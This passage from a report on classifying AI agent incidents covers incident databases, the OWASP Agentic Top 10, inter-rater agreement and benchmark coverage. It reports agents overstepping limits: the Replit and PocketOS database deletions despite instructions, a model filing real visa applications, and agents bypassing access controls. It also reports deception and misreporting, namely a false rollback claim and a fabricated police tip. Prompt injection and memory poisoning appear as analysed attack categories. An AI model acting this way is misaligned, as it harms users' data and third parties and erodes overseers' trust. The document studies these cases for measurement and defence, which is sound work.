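Generation did produce 1,782 scenarios, 21.3 per cent of the set, in which workers gradually lost skills or stopped checking an agent's output. Incident databases are likely to miss this risk because it rarely leads to a single event that someone would report. The percentage does not measure how common the problem is at work. La Malfa and colleagues warn that their frequencies describe only the scenarios, and a different prompt or model might have changed them.

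Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues reported by people who used the tools. They used three language models to narrow these to 789 candidates and confirmed 547 by hand. A similar filter reduced 68,816 papers to 185. Researchers had neglected some of the problems that users reported. Of the confirmed issues, 134 involved destructive operations and 100 involved agents getting around access controls, but none of the papers covered either problem. The papers also supported two categories that appeared in no issues, including the use of outdated or vulnerable software packages.

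The zeros may overstate the neglect, because the first filter kept only papers with certain safety terms in the title or abstract. It would have dropped a paper on accidental deletion that used other words. The issues are limited too, because they cover only problems that developers noticed and chose to report. In the Azure case, the oversized database ran for six months before its owner noticed the problem.

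Definitions based on cases can also be too narrow. Al Hasan and Biswas define a destructive operation as an irreversible command that permanently deletes something. Read strictly, this excludes the Replit deletion, because Lemkin recovered the data. A definition based on what the agent tried to do would include it, whether or not the data could be recovered.

Wang and colleagues revised their categories through more than sixteen rounds, then checked for gaps by sampling 280 database records that their search had passed over. They found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing categories. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers those two databases. But twelve broad categories can fit many new cases, and the check could not cover incidents that neither database had recorded.

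A designer can reduce these blind spots by using several kinds of material and stating whether each category is supported by recorded incidents, demonstrations, generated scenarios or expert reasoning alone. Readers could then tell a common failure from one that is only plausible.

### Causes, mechanisms and outcomes in one list

The Agentic Top 10 has a single dimension, but its entries are different kinds of thing. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) are a cause, Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) is a mechanism, and Cascading Failures (ASI08) are an outcome.

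Suppose an attacker tampers with a plugin, which writes a false supplier account into an agent's memory. The agent later uses its legitimate payment tool to send money to that account, and passes the account number to two other agents, which do the same. The tampered plugin fits ASI04, the false memory ASI06, the payment ASI02 and the spread ASI08. An analyst who assigns only one label has to choose which of these steps to classify, and another analyst may reasonably choose a different one.

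Allowing all four labels keeps the information, but incidents with long chains of events then count more in the totals than simple ones. Separate dimensions would record the plugin as the source, the poisoned memory as the mechanism, the lost money as the harm, and the number of agents affected as a measure of spread.

OWASP can reasonably reply that it wrote the list to raise awareness. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call it a "north star" and "a shared language" in their announcement. A developer who has never considered poisoned memory learns something from ASI06 even if it overlaps with ASI04. Familiar names for causes, attacks and outcomes may also be easier to remember than a table with three dimensions. The announcement gives an example incident for only six of the ten entries, but that is acceptable because a warning is most useful before the first incident.

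This defence works for a training course or a first discussion of a new system, but it doesn't cover everything OWASP has planned. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also announced a programme that helps organisations apply the list and offers certification. Certifying a company against ASI08 requires agreement on which failures count as cascading and which controls belong under the entries for their causes. Organisations that want to count incidents or certify controls should add the missing dimensions and keep the ten names for communication.

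### Renamed and widened categories

A taxonomy has to change as agents change, but each revision can make earlier records harder to interpret. The LLM Top 10 numbers its entries by rank, so a code can refer to different risks in different years. According to Invicti, LLM07 was System Prompt Leakage in the 2025 edition and is Misinformation in the 2026 edition, so a record labeled "LLM07" is ambiguous without the year. Excessive Agency moved from LLM06 to LLM03. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* counts eight entries that changed position.

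System Prompt Leakage, which covered leaks of a developer's standing instructions to a model, was also renamed in 2026, to Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08). The training company SecureFlag explains that the entry now extends to retrieved documents, descriptions of the agent's tools and anything else the application places in the model's context without showing the user.

The effect on a trend can be large. Suppose a company recorded 20 leaked system prompts in 2025 and filed 10 leaks of other hidden text elsewhere. In 2026 it recorded 15 of each. The renamed category includes both, so it appears to grow by 50 per cent, from 20 cases to 30, even though leaks of system prompts fell by a quarter and the total number of leaks did not change.

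Stable identifiers solve part of this problem. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give each risk a permanent web identifier that does not depend on its rank. When they widened "pii-leakage", which covered personal data, into "sensitive-information-leakage", they kept the old identifier as a redirect to the new one. They also tie each audit to a version of the taxonomy, so a test of GPT-4 under version 2.0.0 is still labelled 2.0.0 although the current version is 3.0.0.

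A redirect helps people find the new category, but it doesn't make the old and new counts comparable. To compare them, a company needs to keep the narrower category as a subdivision of the wider one, or reclassify the earlier cases from their original descriptions. If there are too many cases to reclassify, it can classify a random sample under both editions and estimate how much of a change in the count comes from the new definition.

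Changes in scope are hardest to notice when a category keeps its name and number, because an analyst comparing editions might not think to check the definition. Prompt injection is LLM01 in both editions, but Invicti reports that the 2026 entry also covers attacks that work across text, images and other kinds of input, and attacks that persist in a model's memory.

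## Gathering incidents and knowing what the record leaves out

People who build or test a taxonomy, or use one to count incidents, need cases of AI agents causing harm, and nobody keeps a complete list. The cases come mainly from vulnerability advisories, three public databases of AI incidents, company disclosures and court records. Each source leaves out some kinds of incident.

### How each source selects its cases

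Vulnerability advisories, such as CVE records, describe flaws in products. They usually appear because someone found a flaw and reported it to the vendor, even if the flaw hasn't harmed anyone. When an agent does damage with a valid command, as Replit's did, an advisory may never appear.

The AI Incident Database works almost the other way round. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence. The system has a causal role if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. Editors normally leave out attack demonstrations that harmed nobody, so EchoLeak would probably count as an "issue", which the database keeps separate from incidents.

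The definition of near harm is also narrow. An event qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It counts if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The same rule would probably exclude an agent that tried to delete a database and was stopped by its own permission check.

The database depends on people sending in reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the contents depend heavily on what a fairly small group reads.

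AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope. It also covers job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, as *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes. AIAAIC began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes its definition of an incident, which requires an event that "becomes public", so an agent's mistake that a company keeps quiet does not count.

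The OECD's monitor selects cases automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They also classify each article, and the event gets the most common label. If two out of three articles about an incident read like reports of a hazard, the monitor records it as a hazard.

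OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is a typical entry from this process, with an AI-generated summary of the damage to a rental management platform. The monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, which can inflate the count considerably. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025 and found 85 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, four separate cases remained.

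Combining the three databases does not remove their common bias. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools 9,705 entries from them and describes all three as based on news reports. An event that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from all three.

Company disclosures can fill some of this gap, but companies choose what to look for and what to publish. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. None went through, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

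Companies differ greatly in how much they publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the independent evaluator METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more of the incidents because it described more of them in enough detail to use, not because its agents misbehave more often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that a company's count depends on how much it invests in detection, and that its criteria may change over time.

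Financial filings are another form of disclosure, but they cover only some companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It had to leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which its data linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Court records can establish dates and details that news reports lack, and Atherton and McGregor prefer them to journalism when the public can read and understand them. But a complaint contains allegations, which remain unproven if the case settles without an admission. Court records also cover only harms that someone has the money and evidence to pursue. The OECD plans to add court rulings to its monitor but has not yet done so.

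### How events drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must survive. Someone must then report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

Losses multiply from one filter to the next. If each of the six filters let through half of the events that reached it, only one event in 64 would get into the database. Nobody knows the actual proportions, and they differ between types of harm. The Replit deletion was sudden and easy to attribute, and it happened to an English-speaking founder who posted about it. By contrast, the owner of the oversized cloud database described by Al Hasan and Biswas took six months to notice anything wrong.

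*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, identifies growing dependence on a system as another slow harm that databases undercount. It also notes that the three databases rely mainly on English-language sources, so they are likely to miss harm in much of the world.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General databases do not consistently record what an agent could access, who triggered its behaviour or whether a safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to collect these details. Its September 2026 version covers events disclosed from 2022 onwards.

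Enkrypt AI searched 17 kinds of source for its *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), including incident databases, advisories, company reports, academic demonstrations, press coverage and court records. It gathered leads by source and never by type of attack, because searching for prompt injection, for instance, would have filled the registry with prompt injection incidents.

The search produced 602 candidates. Many described the same events, so Kumar and colleagues looked for matching identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the same vendor and date, and similar titles. One person reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

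Each record needs at least one source that the team retrieved, with an exact quotation that supports the event or vulnerability. Another 52 leads had no such source, so the team left them out of every statistic. It rates 457 records as high-confidence and 30, which rely on secondary reports, as medium-confidence. A quotation proves only that the source made a claim, so some details may still be wrong.

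A record can represent one event, a coordinated advisory, a distinct vulnerability or a whole campaign. An attack campaign with thousands of victims and a bug that one researcher demonstrated once each get one record. A vulnerability and its later use by attackers get separate records only if the later event has its own source and raises its own question about harm. Percentages from the registry are therefore shares of records and don't directly measure the number of people affected.

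The registry separates realized harm from demonstrated capability, but a research demonstration can occasionally count as realized harm. In one such demonstration, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked all 487 records while able to see those labels. This can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in how dangerous agents appear. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they froze the data for the paper. Readers can check the sources for individual records but can't easily identify events the team missed.

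### How an event becomes public

The registry's most important result comes from comparing realized harm across four routes to disclosure. An "in the wild" incident is an attack or attempted attack that someone observed in actual use. A safety failure has no attacker. In a responsible disclosure, a product vulnerability becomes public through a report to or by the product's vendor. A research demonstration shows what an attack could do.

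| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The 38 per cent in the last row depends mostly on how many records came by each route. Without the 199 responsible disclosures, the share would be 63 per cent, although the agents would be just as dangerous. If security researchers made more disclosures, the share would fall.

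The high shares should be interpreted with similar care. In the registry, 95 per cent of safety failures had consequences, but people rarely publicise an agent's mistake if nothing came of it. Companies also seldom report attacks that their defences stopped, so the 84 per cent figure for attacks in the wild doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

Kumar and colleagues also report a narrower figure for what they call the primary population, the records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. This excludes driverless cars and similar machines, as well as cases where a person acted on a model's answer. Of the 336 records in this population, 81 (24 per cent) involved realized harm.

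A standard formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 20 to 29 per cent around this figure. The formula treats the records as independent, but many come from the same publishers. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole publishers instead of single records, the interval widened to 15 to 38 per cent.

The largest source, a security research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which report realized harm. Removing it raises the share of records with realized harm to 31 per cent. Removing the ten largest sources leaves 166 records, of which 67, or 40 per cent, report realized harm. None of these figures is the correct one, because removing a prolific publisher does not make the remaining records representative.

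### The missing denominator

Even a perfect list of incidents would not show how often agents fail, because it leaves out the total number of runs. If one company's agents cause ten incidents in a thousand runs and another's cause ten in a million, both companies have ten entries in the list, although the first company's failure rate is a thousand times higher.

A count of recorded incidents combines three quantities:

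recorded incidents = number of runs × incidents per run × share of incidents recorded

If the incident count triples in a year, people may be using agents three times as much, agents may have become three times as likely to cause harm, or journalists may be covering three times as many failures. These changes can also have opposite effects on the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that public interest in AI increases reporting, while individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine.

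Mengesha and colleagues show how much the denominator can matter. They estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. These harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but all conversations seeking such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

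Over the same two years, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Someone who looked only at the database might have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

The estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen at only 58.6 per cent. For most types of AI harm, even this much information on use is not public.

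### Why harm seems to rise with autonomy

The registry labels each agent by how much it did without human approval in the event. In the primary population, the share of records with realized harm is 8 per cent for both assistants and agents that need approval for important actions, 24 per cent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. These differences do not by themselves show that autonomy makes agents several times more harmful.

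The groups also differ in how their events became public. In the table below, "field events" are attacks in the wild and safety failures, and "research reports" are responsible disclosures and research demonstrations.

| Autonomy | Field events, as a share of records | Realized harm in field events | Realized harm in research reports | Realized harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 8% |
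| Approval needed | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 54% |

The first and last columns are almost the same. At every level of autonomy, most field events involved harm and almost no research reports did; across all four groups, the rates were 83 and 1 per cent. If every group had these two rates, the overall shares involving harm would be 8, 8, 26 and 47 per cent, so the mix of field events and research reports accounts for most of the apparent rise.

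This does not prove that autonomy is safe. If autonomous agents do more damage, they will cause more field events, which would also explain the figures in the first column. Alternatively, security researchers may prefer to test office assistants. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of runs at each level of autonomy, preferably for similar agents doing similar work. The registry doesn't have this data, and its approval group contains only two field events.

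### What companies must report

Governments could improve the record by requiring companies to report incidents. A few reporting requirements are in force as of early December 2026, but they cover a small part of what agents do.

| Rule | Who must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
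| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Postponed |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

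The United States has no equivalent federal law. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. In October the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, but Hoefer reports that the task force then put an official in charge of designing the process. The next day, federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

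Existing reporting thresholds can exclude serious events. In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, whose rules do not require an independent investigation.

These laws are even less likely to cover smaller failures. A start-up that builds a coding agent on another company's model would normally have no duty to report that the agent deleted a customer database. Even when companies do report, the public may learn nothing. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement under EU or Californian law to publish the reports.

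A broader duty to disclose incidents would create its own bias. Kumar and colleagues point to a public database of data breaches whose maintainers warn that disclosure laws skew its contents. Legal definitions would still affect which agent incidents people saw, but analysts could account for them because they would be written down.

### Near misses and records of use

Some events are worth recording even though they cause no harm. In aviation, people can report safety problems confidentially through a scheme run by NASA. A similar scheme for agents could collect cases where a permission check blocked an attempted deletion, which the AI Incident Database would probably exclude. The Agent Incident Registry needs this kind of information because the sources for 390 of its 487 records don't report whether a safeguard worked.

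Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a reporting channel that hides engineers' identities so they could describe failures without fear of retaliation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal from more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, under which participants would disclose certain agent failures and keep detailed records of them.

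These schemes would reveal more about how agents fail, but they would not provide failure rates. NASA warns that its voluntary reports cannot show the total number of problems or a stable trend. The aviation industry can measure progress because it also tracks how far passengers fly. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

The companies that run agents hold the equivalent figures. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calls access to their internal audit data the most direct way to obtain denominators. A company would need to log the number of runs, the permissions in each, the harmful actions its controls blocked and those that got through. If its agents attempted 12 unauthorised deletions in 40,000 runs and its controls stopped 11, the company would know how often agents attempted such deletions and how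 well its controls had worked. A public catalogue would contain, at most, the one deletion that succeeded.

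## Testing whether the categories fit the cases and can be applied consistently

If a company counts 12 attempted deletions in its agents' logs, that number depends on somebody's judgment of what an attempted deletion is. If a colleague reads the same logs and counts 9, a change in next year's figure may be due to a different reader rather than a change in the agents' behavior. Anyone counting with a taxonomy should therefore check its consistency (whether people working separately give the same case the same label) and its coverage (whether every case fits somewhere).

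### Agreement beyond chance

To test consistency, two people label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The share of cases on which they agree is easy to calculate, but it can look high just because one category is very common. For example, suppose two analysts each sort 100 incidents into Tool Misuse (ASI02) and Rogue Agents (ASI10). If both put nearly all of them in Tool Misuse, they will agree on most incidents even if they never agree on which ones belong in Rogue Agents.

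| | Analyst B: Tool Misuse | Analyst B: Rogue Agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: Tool Misuse | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Analyst A: Rogue Agents | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The analysts agree on 80 incidents, but each of them chose Tool Misuse 80 per cent of the time and Rogue Agents 20 per cent. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have chosen Tool Misuse in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and Rogue Agents in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so they would still have agreed on 68 per cent.

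Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the two analysts, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means as much as chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the analysts had used each category half the time and still agreed on 80 incidents, expected agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa would have been 0.6. Two studies with different cases can therefore report different kappas for equally clear definitions. A designer often learns more from the table than from kappa, because the table shows which categories people confuse.

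Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each case, it calculates the share of rater pairs that chose the same label, then averages these shares across cases. Twenty raters form 190 pairs. If 18 of them choose one label and the other two each choose a label nobody else chose, 153 pairs agree, or 81 per cent.

### Twenty participants and eleven scenarios

Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *EvoRiskBench*. Their benchmark contains attacks on agents that work with files, code and outside services. It sorts the attacks by nine entry points, such as a retrieved document or a message from another agent, and by five direct technical effects, such as data tampering.

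Twenty volunteers with experience in security or agent development classified 11 short scenarios, six by entry point and five by effect, without seeing the intended labels. The most common answer was the intended one in every scenario. Fleiss' kappa was 0.904 for entry points, 0.723 for effects and 0.841 for all 11 scenarios. The separate figures are more informative because the combined one treats the 14 categories as a single list, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. Volunteers disagreed most on an effect scenario in which 15 of the 20 gave the same answer, so at most 61 per cent of pairs of volunteers agreed.

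These scores are good, but the test was fairly easy. Kuang and colleagues selected the scenarios to represent their categories, so each had an intended answer, whereas real incident reports often leave out important facts or describe several failures at once. There were also only six scenarios for nine entry points, so at least three entry points had no scenario of their own. Participants mainly named communication between agents and delegation to subagents as the areas where boundaries were hard to interpret. Yet at least 90 per cent of them agreed on every entry-point scenario, which suggests that the scenarios didn't test the difficult boundaries.

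More participants would not have made up for the small number of scenarios, because even with 20 people, a precise measure of agreement on 11 scenarios doesn't show how well they would agree on another. Replacing one unanimous entry-point scenario with one that split the participants evenly between two categories would have lowered kappa for entry points from 0.90 to about 0.8. A harder test would draw cases at random from incident reports and add some close to a boundary between categories.

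### Training, consensus and visible labels

Al Hasan and Biswas tested their taxonomy of coding-assistant failures on real problem reports. Two annotators first labelled 100 reports jointly as training, then independently labelled sets of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93 and 1.00.

This is better evidence than agreement on invented scenarios, but it comes from people who had been trained, and an auditor who has only the published definitions may do worse. The two sets were also small for a taxonomy with 33 types of risk, so many types can only have come up once or twice, if at all.

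For the remaining reports, three annotators worked independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. Discussion probably improved the labels, but the final version doesn't show how often the annotators disagreed. Researchers can still measure agreement if they keep the labels from before the discussion and calculate kappa on those. If a case can have several labels, they can treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and report a kappa for each, so that high agreement on a few clear categories doesn't hide low agreement on a confusing one.

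The second review of the Agent Incident Registry can't provide a kappa, because the reviewer could see the existing labels. If two codes fit a record equally well, two people choosing between them at random would agree only half the time. But a reviewer who sees one of those codes already assigned will probably accept it, so agreement will look almost perfect however ambiguous the codes are. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no agreement statistic. They could still obtain one by hiding the labels on a random sample of records and asking two new people to code it.

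The team did measure how much one kind of doubtful label affects its results. In 113 records, it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. Among all the records coded as an agent acting, 33 per cent involved realized harm. Without the debatable records, the share was 32 per cent. Settling every debatable record in the direction that most lowered the share gave 27 per cent, and settling them in the direction that most raised it gave 42 per cent. This range accounts only for doubts that the team noticed.

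### Precision and recall

Language models can label far more reports than people can. Researchers usually judge them by comparing their labels with reference labels, using two measures:

precision = cases correctly placed in the category / all cases the model placed there

recall = cases correctly placed in the category / all cases that belong there

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports describe destructive deletions. A model labels 60 reports as deletions and is right about 40 of them. Its precision is 67 per cent (40 of 60) and its recall is 80 per cent (40 of 50). Counting the model's labels would give 60 deletions, 20 per cent too many, and would still miss 10 real ones. A team that uses the model to find reports for human review can tolerate low precision, but it needs high recall because nobody will look at the reports the model rejects.

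Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In this example it is 73 per cent. Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents models that classify requests to agents and agents' responses as risky or not. All scored at least 94 per cent on the developers' own test sets. The largest scored 91.29 per cent on samples adapted from five other benchmarks.

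The reference labels came from a majority vote of seven language models. If those models share a mistake, a system that repeats it is scored as correct. Human reference labels have a similar limit, because when two analysts agree as little as the pair in the table above, a model's precision depends on which analyst supplied the reference.

Precision also falls when the category is rare. A filter that catches 94 per cent of risky requests and wrongly flags 6 per cent of harmless ones has a precision of 94 per cent if half of all requests are risky, as is roughly true of *SingGuard-NSFA*'s test sets. If one request in a thousand is risky, the same filter's precision is below 2 per cent.

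### Classifying the Replit deletion

High agreement is hard to reach when two definitions fit the same act. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the Replit deletion as their example of Rogue Agents (ASI10), a category they associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The registry's rule for this code requires harmful or deceptive behaviour outside the agent's intended function or "authorized scope". The deletion seems to qualify, because Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes.

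The registry's rule for Tool Misuse (ASI02) requires that the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its "granted privileges". The case also seems to fit this rule, because the agent used ordinary database commands that its access to the production database allowed.

The two rules depend on different kinds of permission. An analyst who looks at what the system allowed will choose ASI02, and one who looks at what the user allowed will choose ASI10, even if both know every fact of the case. A written rule for actions that the system permits but the user forbids would help them agree, whereas more careful reading would not.

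A third code, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), could also have applied if Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement about the rollback and abandoned the data.

OWASP's example for Tool Misuse, an incident involving the coding assistant Amazon Q, raises a similar problem. Al Hasan and Biswas describe how a compromised extension release nearly distributed unsafe code. Under the registry's rules, a compromised update is evidence for Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04). An analyst who learned the categories from OWASP's examples could therefore label new cases differently from one who learned them from the registry's rules.

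### Classifying a false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The tip never reached the police, who learned of it in October, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

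The model's instructions affect which category fits the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and any "destructive" submission, but left the model free to submit other forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

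Tool Misuse fits well. The model could use web forms, its instructions did not forbid them, and it used one badly. Rogue Agents is harder to judge. The tip was deceptive, but the rule also requires the agent to have gone outside its function or scope. One analyst might say it had not, since submitting a form was a normal example task. Another might count a false witness statement as "destructive", or argue that no sensible reading of the task included lying to the police.

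Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a separate category for such cases, in which Claude submits a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". This avoids the question of scope, but somebody still has to decide which forms are sensitive. Anthropic describes most of the actions in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That doesn't describe the tip well, since the published instructions left the model free to submit the form.

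If a detective had followed up the tip, the case would also have met the registry's rule for ASI09, which requires a person to rely on false output and take the consequential action. The case would have received the extra code only because of what the police did, even though the model's behavior was the same.

Narrower questions would make both incidents easier to record.

| Question | Replit deletion | False police tip |
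|---|---|---|
| Did the system allow the action? | Yes | Yes |
| Did an instruction forbid it? | Yes, the freeze | Not explicitly |
| Did an attacker steer the agent? | None reported | None reported |
| Did the agent make a false statement? | Yes, about the rollback | Yes, in the tip |
| Did someone take a harmful step because of it? | No | No |

Two analysts would probably agree on most of these answers. A fixed rule could then convert the answers into OWASP's codes. Any remaining disagreement would be about the rule, and analysts would need to settle it only once.

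### Coverage and overlap

Coverage is the share of in-scope cases that fit at least one category. Kumar and colleagues put 451 of their 487 records within the scope of the Agentic Top 10. Most of the other 36 are perception and planning failures in systems that don't use generative AI. Every in-scope record has at least one category, so coverage is 100 per cent.

The 451 records have 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 records have more than one. Some of this overlap is useful, because an incident can involve a tampered plugin and then a harmful payment. Some may come from two categories that describe the same act, as ASI02 and ASI10 do for the Replit deletion. The average doesn't distinguish these two sources of overlap, but an analyst could by linking each code to the step in the incident that justifies it.

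Loose categories make full coverage easy. A list that ends with "other" covers every case, and so does a list whose only category is "harmful event". The second list would also produce perfect raw agreement, but its kappa would be undefined because observed and expected agreement would both be 1, making the formula zero divided by zero.

The registry defines ASI10 fairly loosely. It includes agents that an adversary operates, so it can cover both an agent that ignores its user and one that obeys a criminal. The team's coding method also favoured full coverage. For 175 of the 451 records, the codes came only from rules applied to other fields in the record. Kumar and colleagues point out that complete coverage does not independently validate the categories.

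Asking experts about coverage is a weak substitute for trying the categories on cases. In the study by Kuang and colleagues, all 20 participants agreed that the entry points covered the field well, but only 75 per cent reported no obvious missing category. Comparing a taxonomy with other lists is also a weak substitute. It helps readers move between the lists, but it cannot reveal a risk that all of them omit. *SingGuard-NSFA*, for example, describes its taxonomy as validated against OWASP's guidelines, and reports that it covers six of the ten entries in the Agentic Top 10 and eight of the ten in the LLM Top 10.

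A stronger test is to fix the definitions, then apply them to incidents that nobody used to write them. The registry's data cutoff was 5 September 2026, so the false police tip, which became public in October, could be part of such a test. Analysts would record which new cases fit no category and which they could fit only by stretching a definition.

### What a set of tests leaves out

The same method can show which kinds of failure a benchmark covers. Kumar and colleagues applied it to InjecAgent, the benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in tools' responses. They matched each tool in the benchmark to the kind of deployed agent it most resembled, then compared the result with the 12 attack surfaces (the kinds of system involved in incidents) in their registry.

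| Attack surface | Share of InjecAgent's cases | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 18% | 186 |
| Browser agent | 41% | 434 |
| Enterprise assistant | 41% | 434 |
| The other nine, including memory stores and multi-agent systems | 0% | 0 |

The 1,054 cases come from pairing each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacker cases. An eighteenth tool would add 62 cases, but every one would still involve an attacker. The registry's 92 failures that involved no attacker include destructive commands and posts that nobody had told the agent to publish.

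The count of three surfaces excludes the general-purpose agent framework in which InjecAgent runs its cases, although the registry lists that as one of its 12 surfaces. Kumar and colleagues left it out because they wanted to know which deployed products the cases resembled. Including it would have raised the count to four.

How much a benchmark appears to cover depends on the taxonomy used to assess it. Kuang and colleagues credit InjecAgent with full coverage of three of their nine entry points and partial coverage of two more. They credit their own benchmark with covering all nine entry points and all five effects, because they wrote ten tasks for each of the 45 combinations. But their taxonomy includes only attacks that use planted content, so it excludes failures without an attacker, such as the Replit deletion.

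To test for such failures, testers change the agent's situation without planting any hostile text. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the work, the starting conditions, the permissions and the options for recovery. For example, a tester could give a coding agent a database update that keeps failing, working credentials for a copy of the production database, and an instruction to change nothing until Monday. The agent passes if it stops, reports the problem and leaves the copy intact.

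## Collecting expert judgment

Few organisations publish failure rates, and most lists of agent risks rely instead on what experts think matters. How far to trust such a list depends on who the experts were, what question they answered and how much they disagreed.

### How OWASP made the Agentic Top 10

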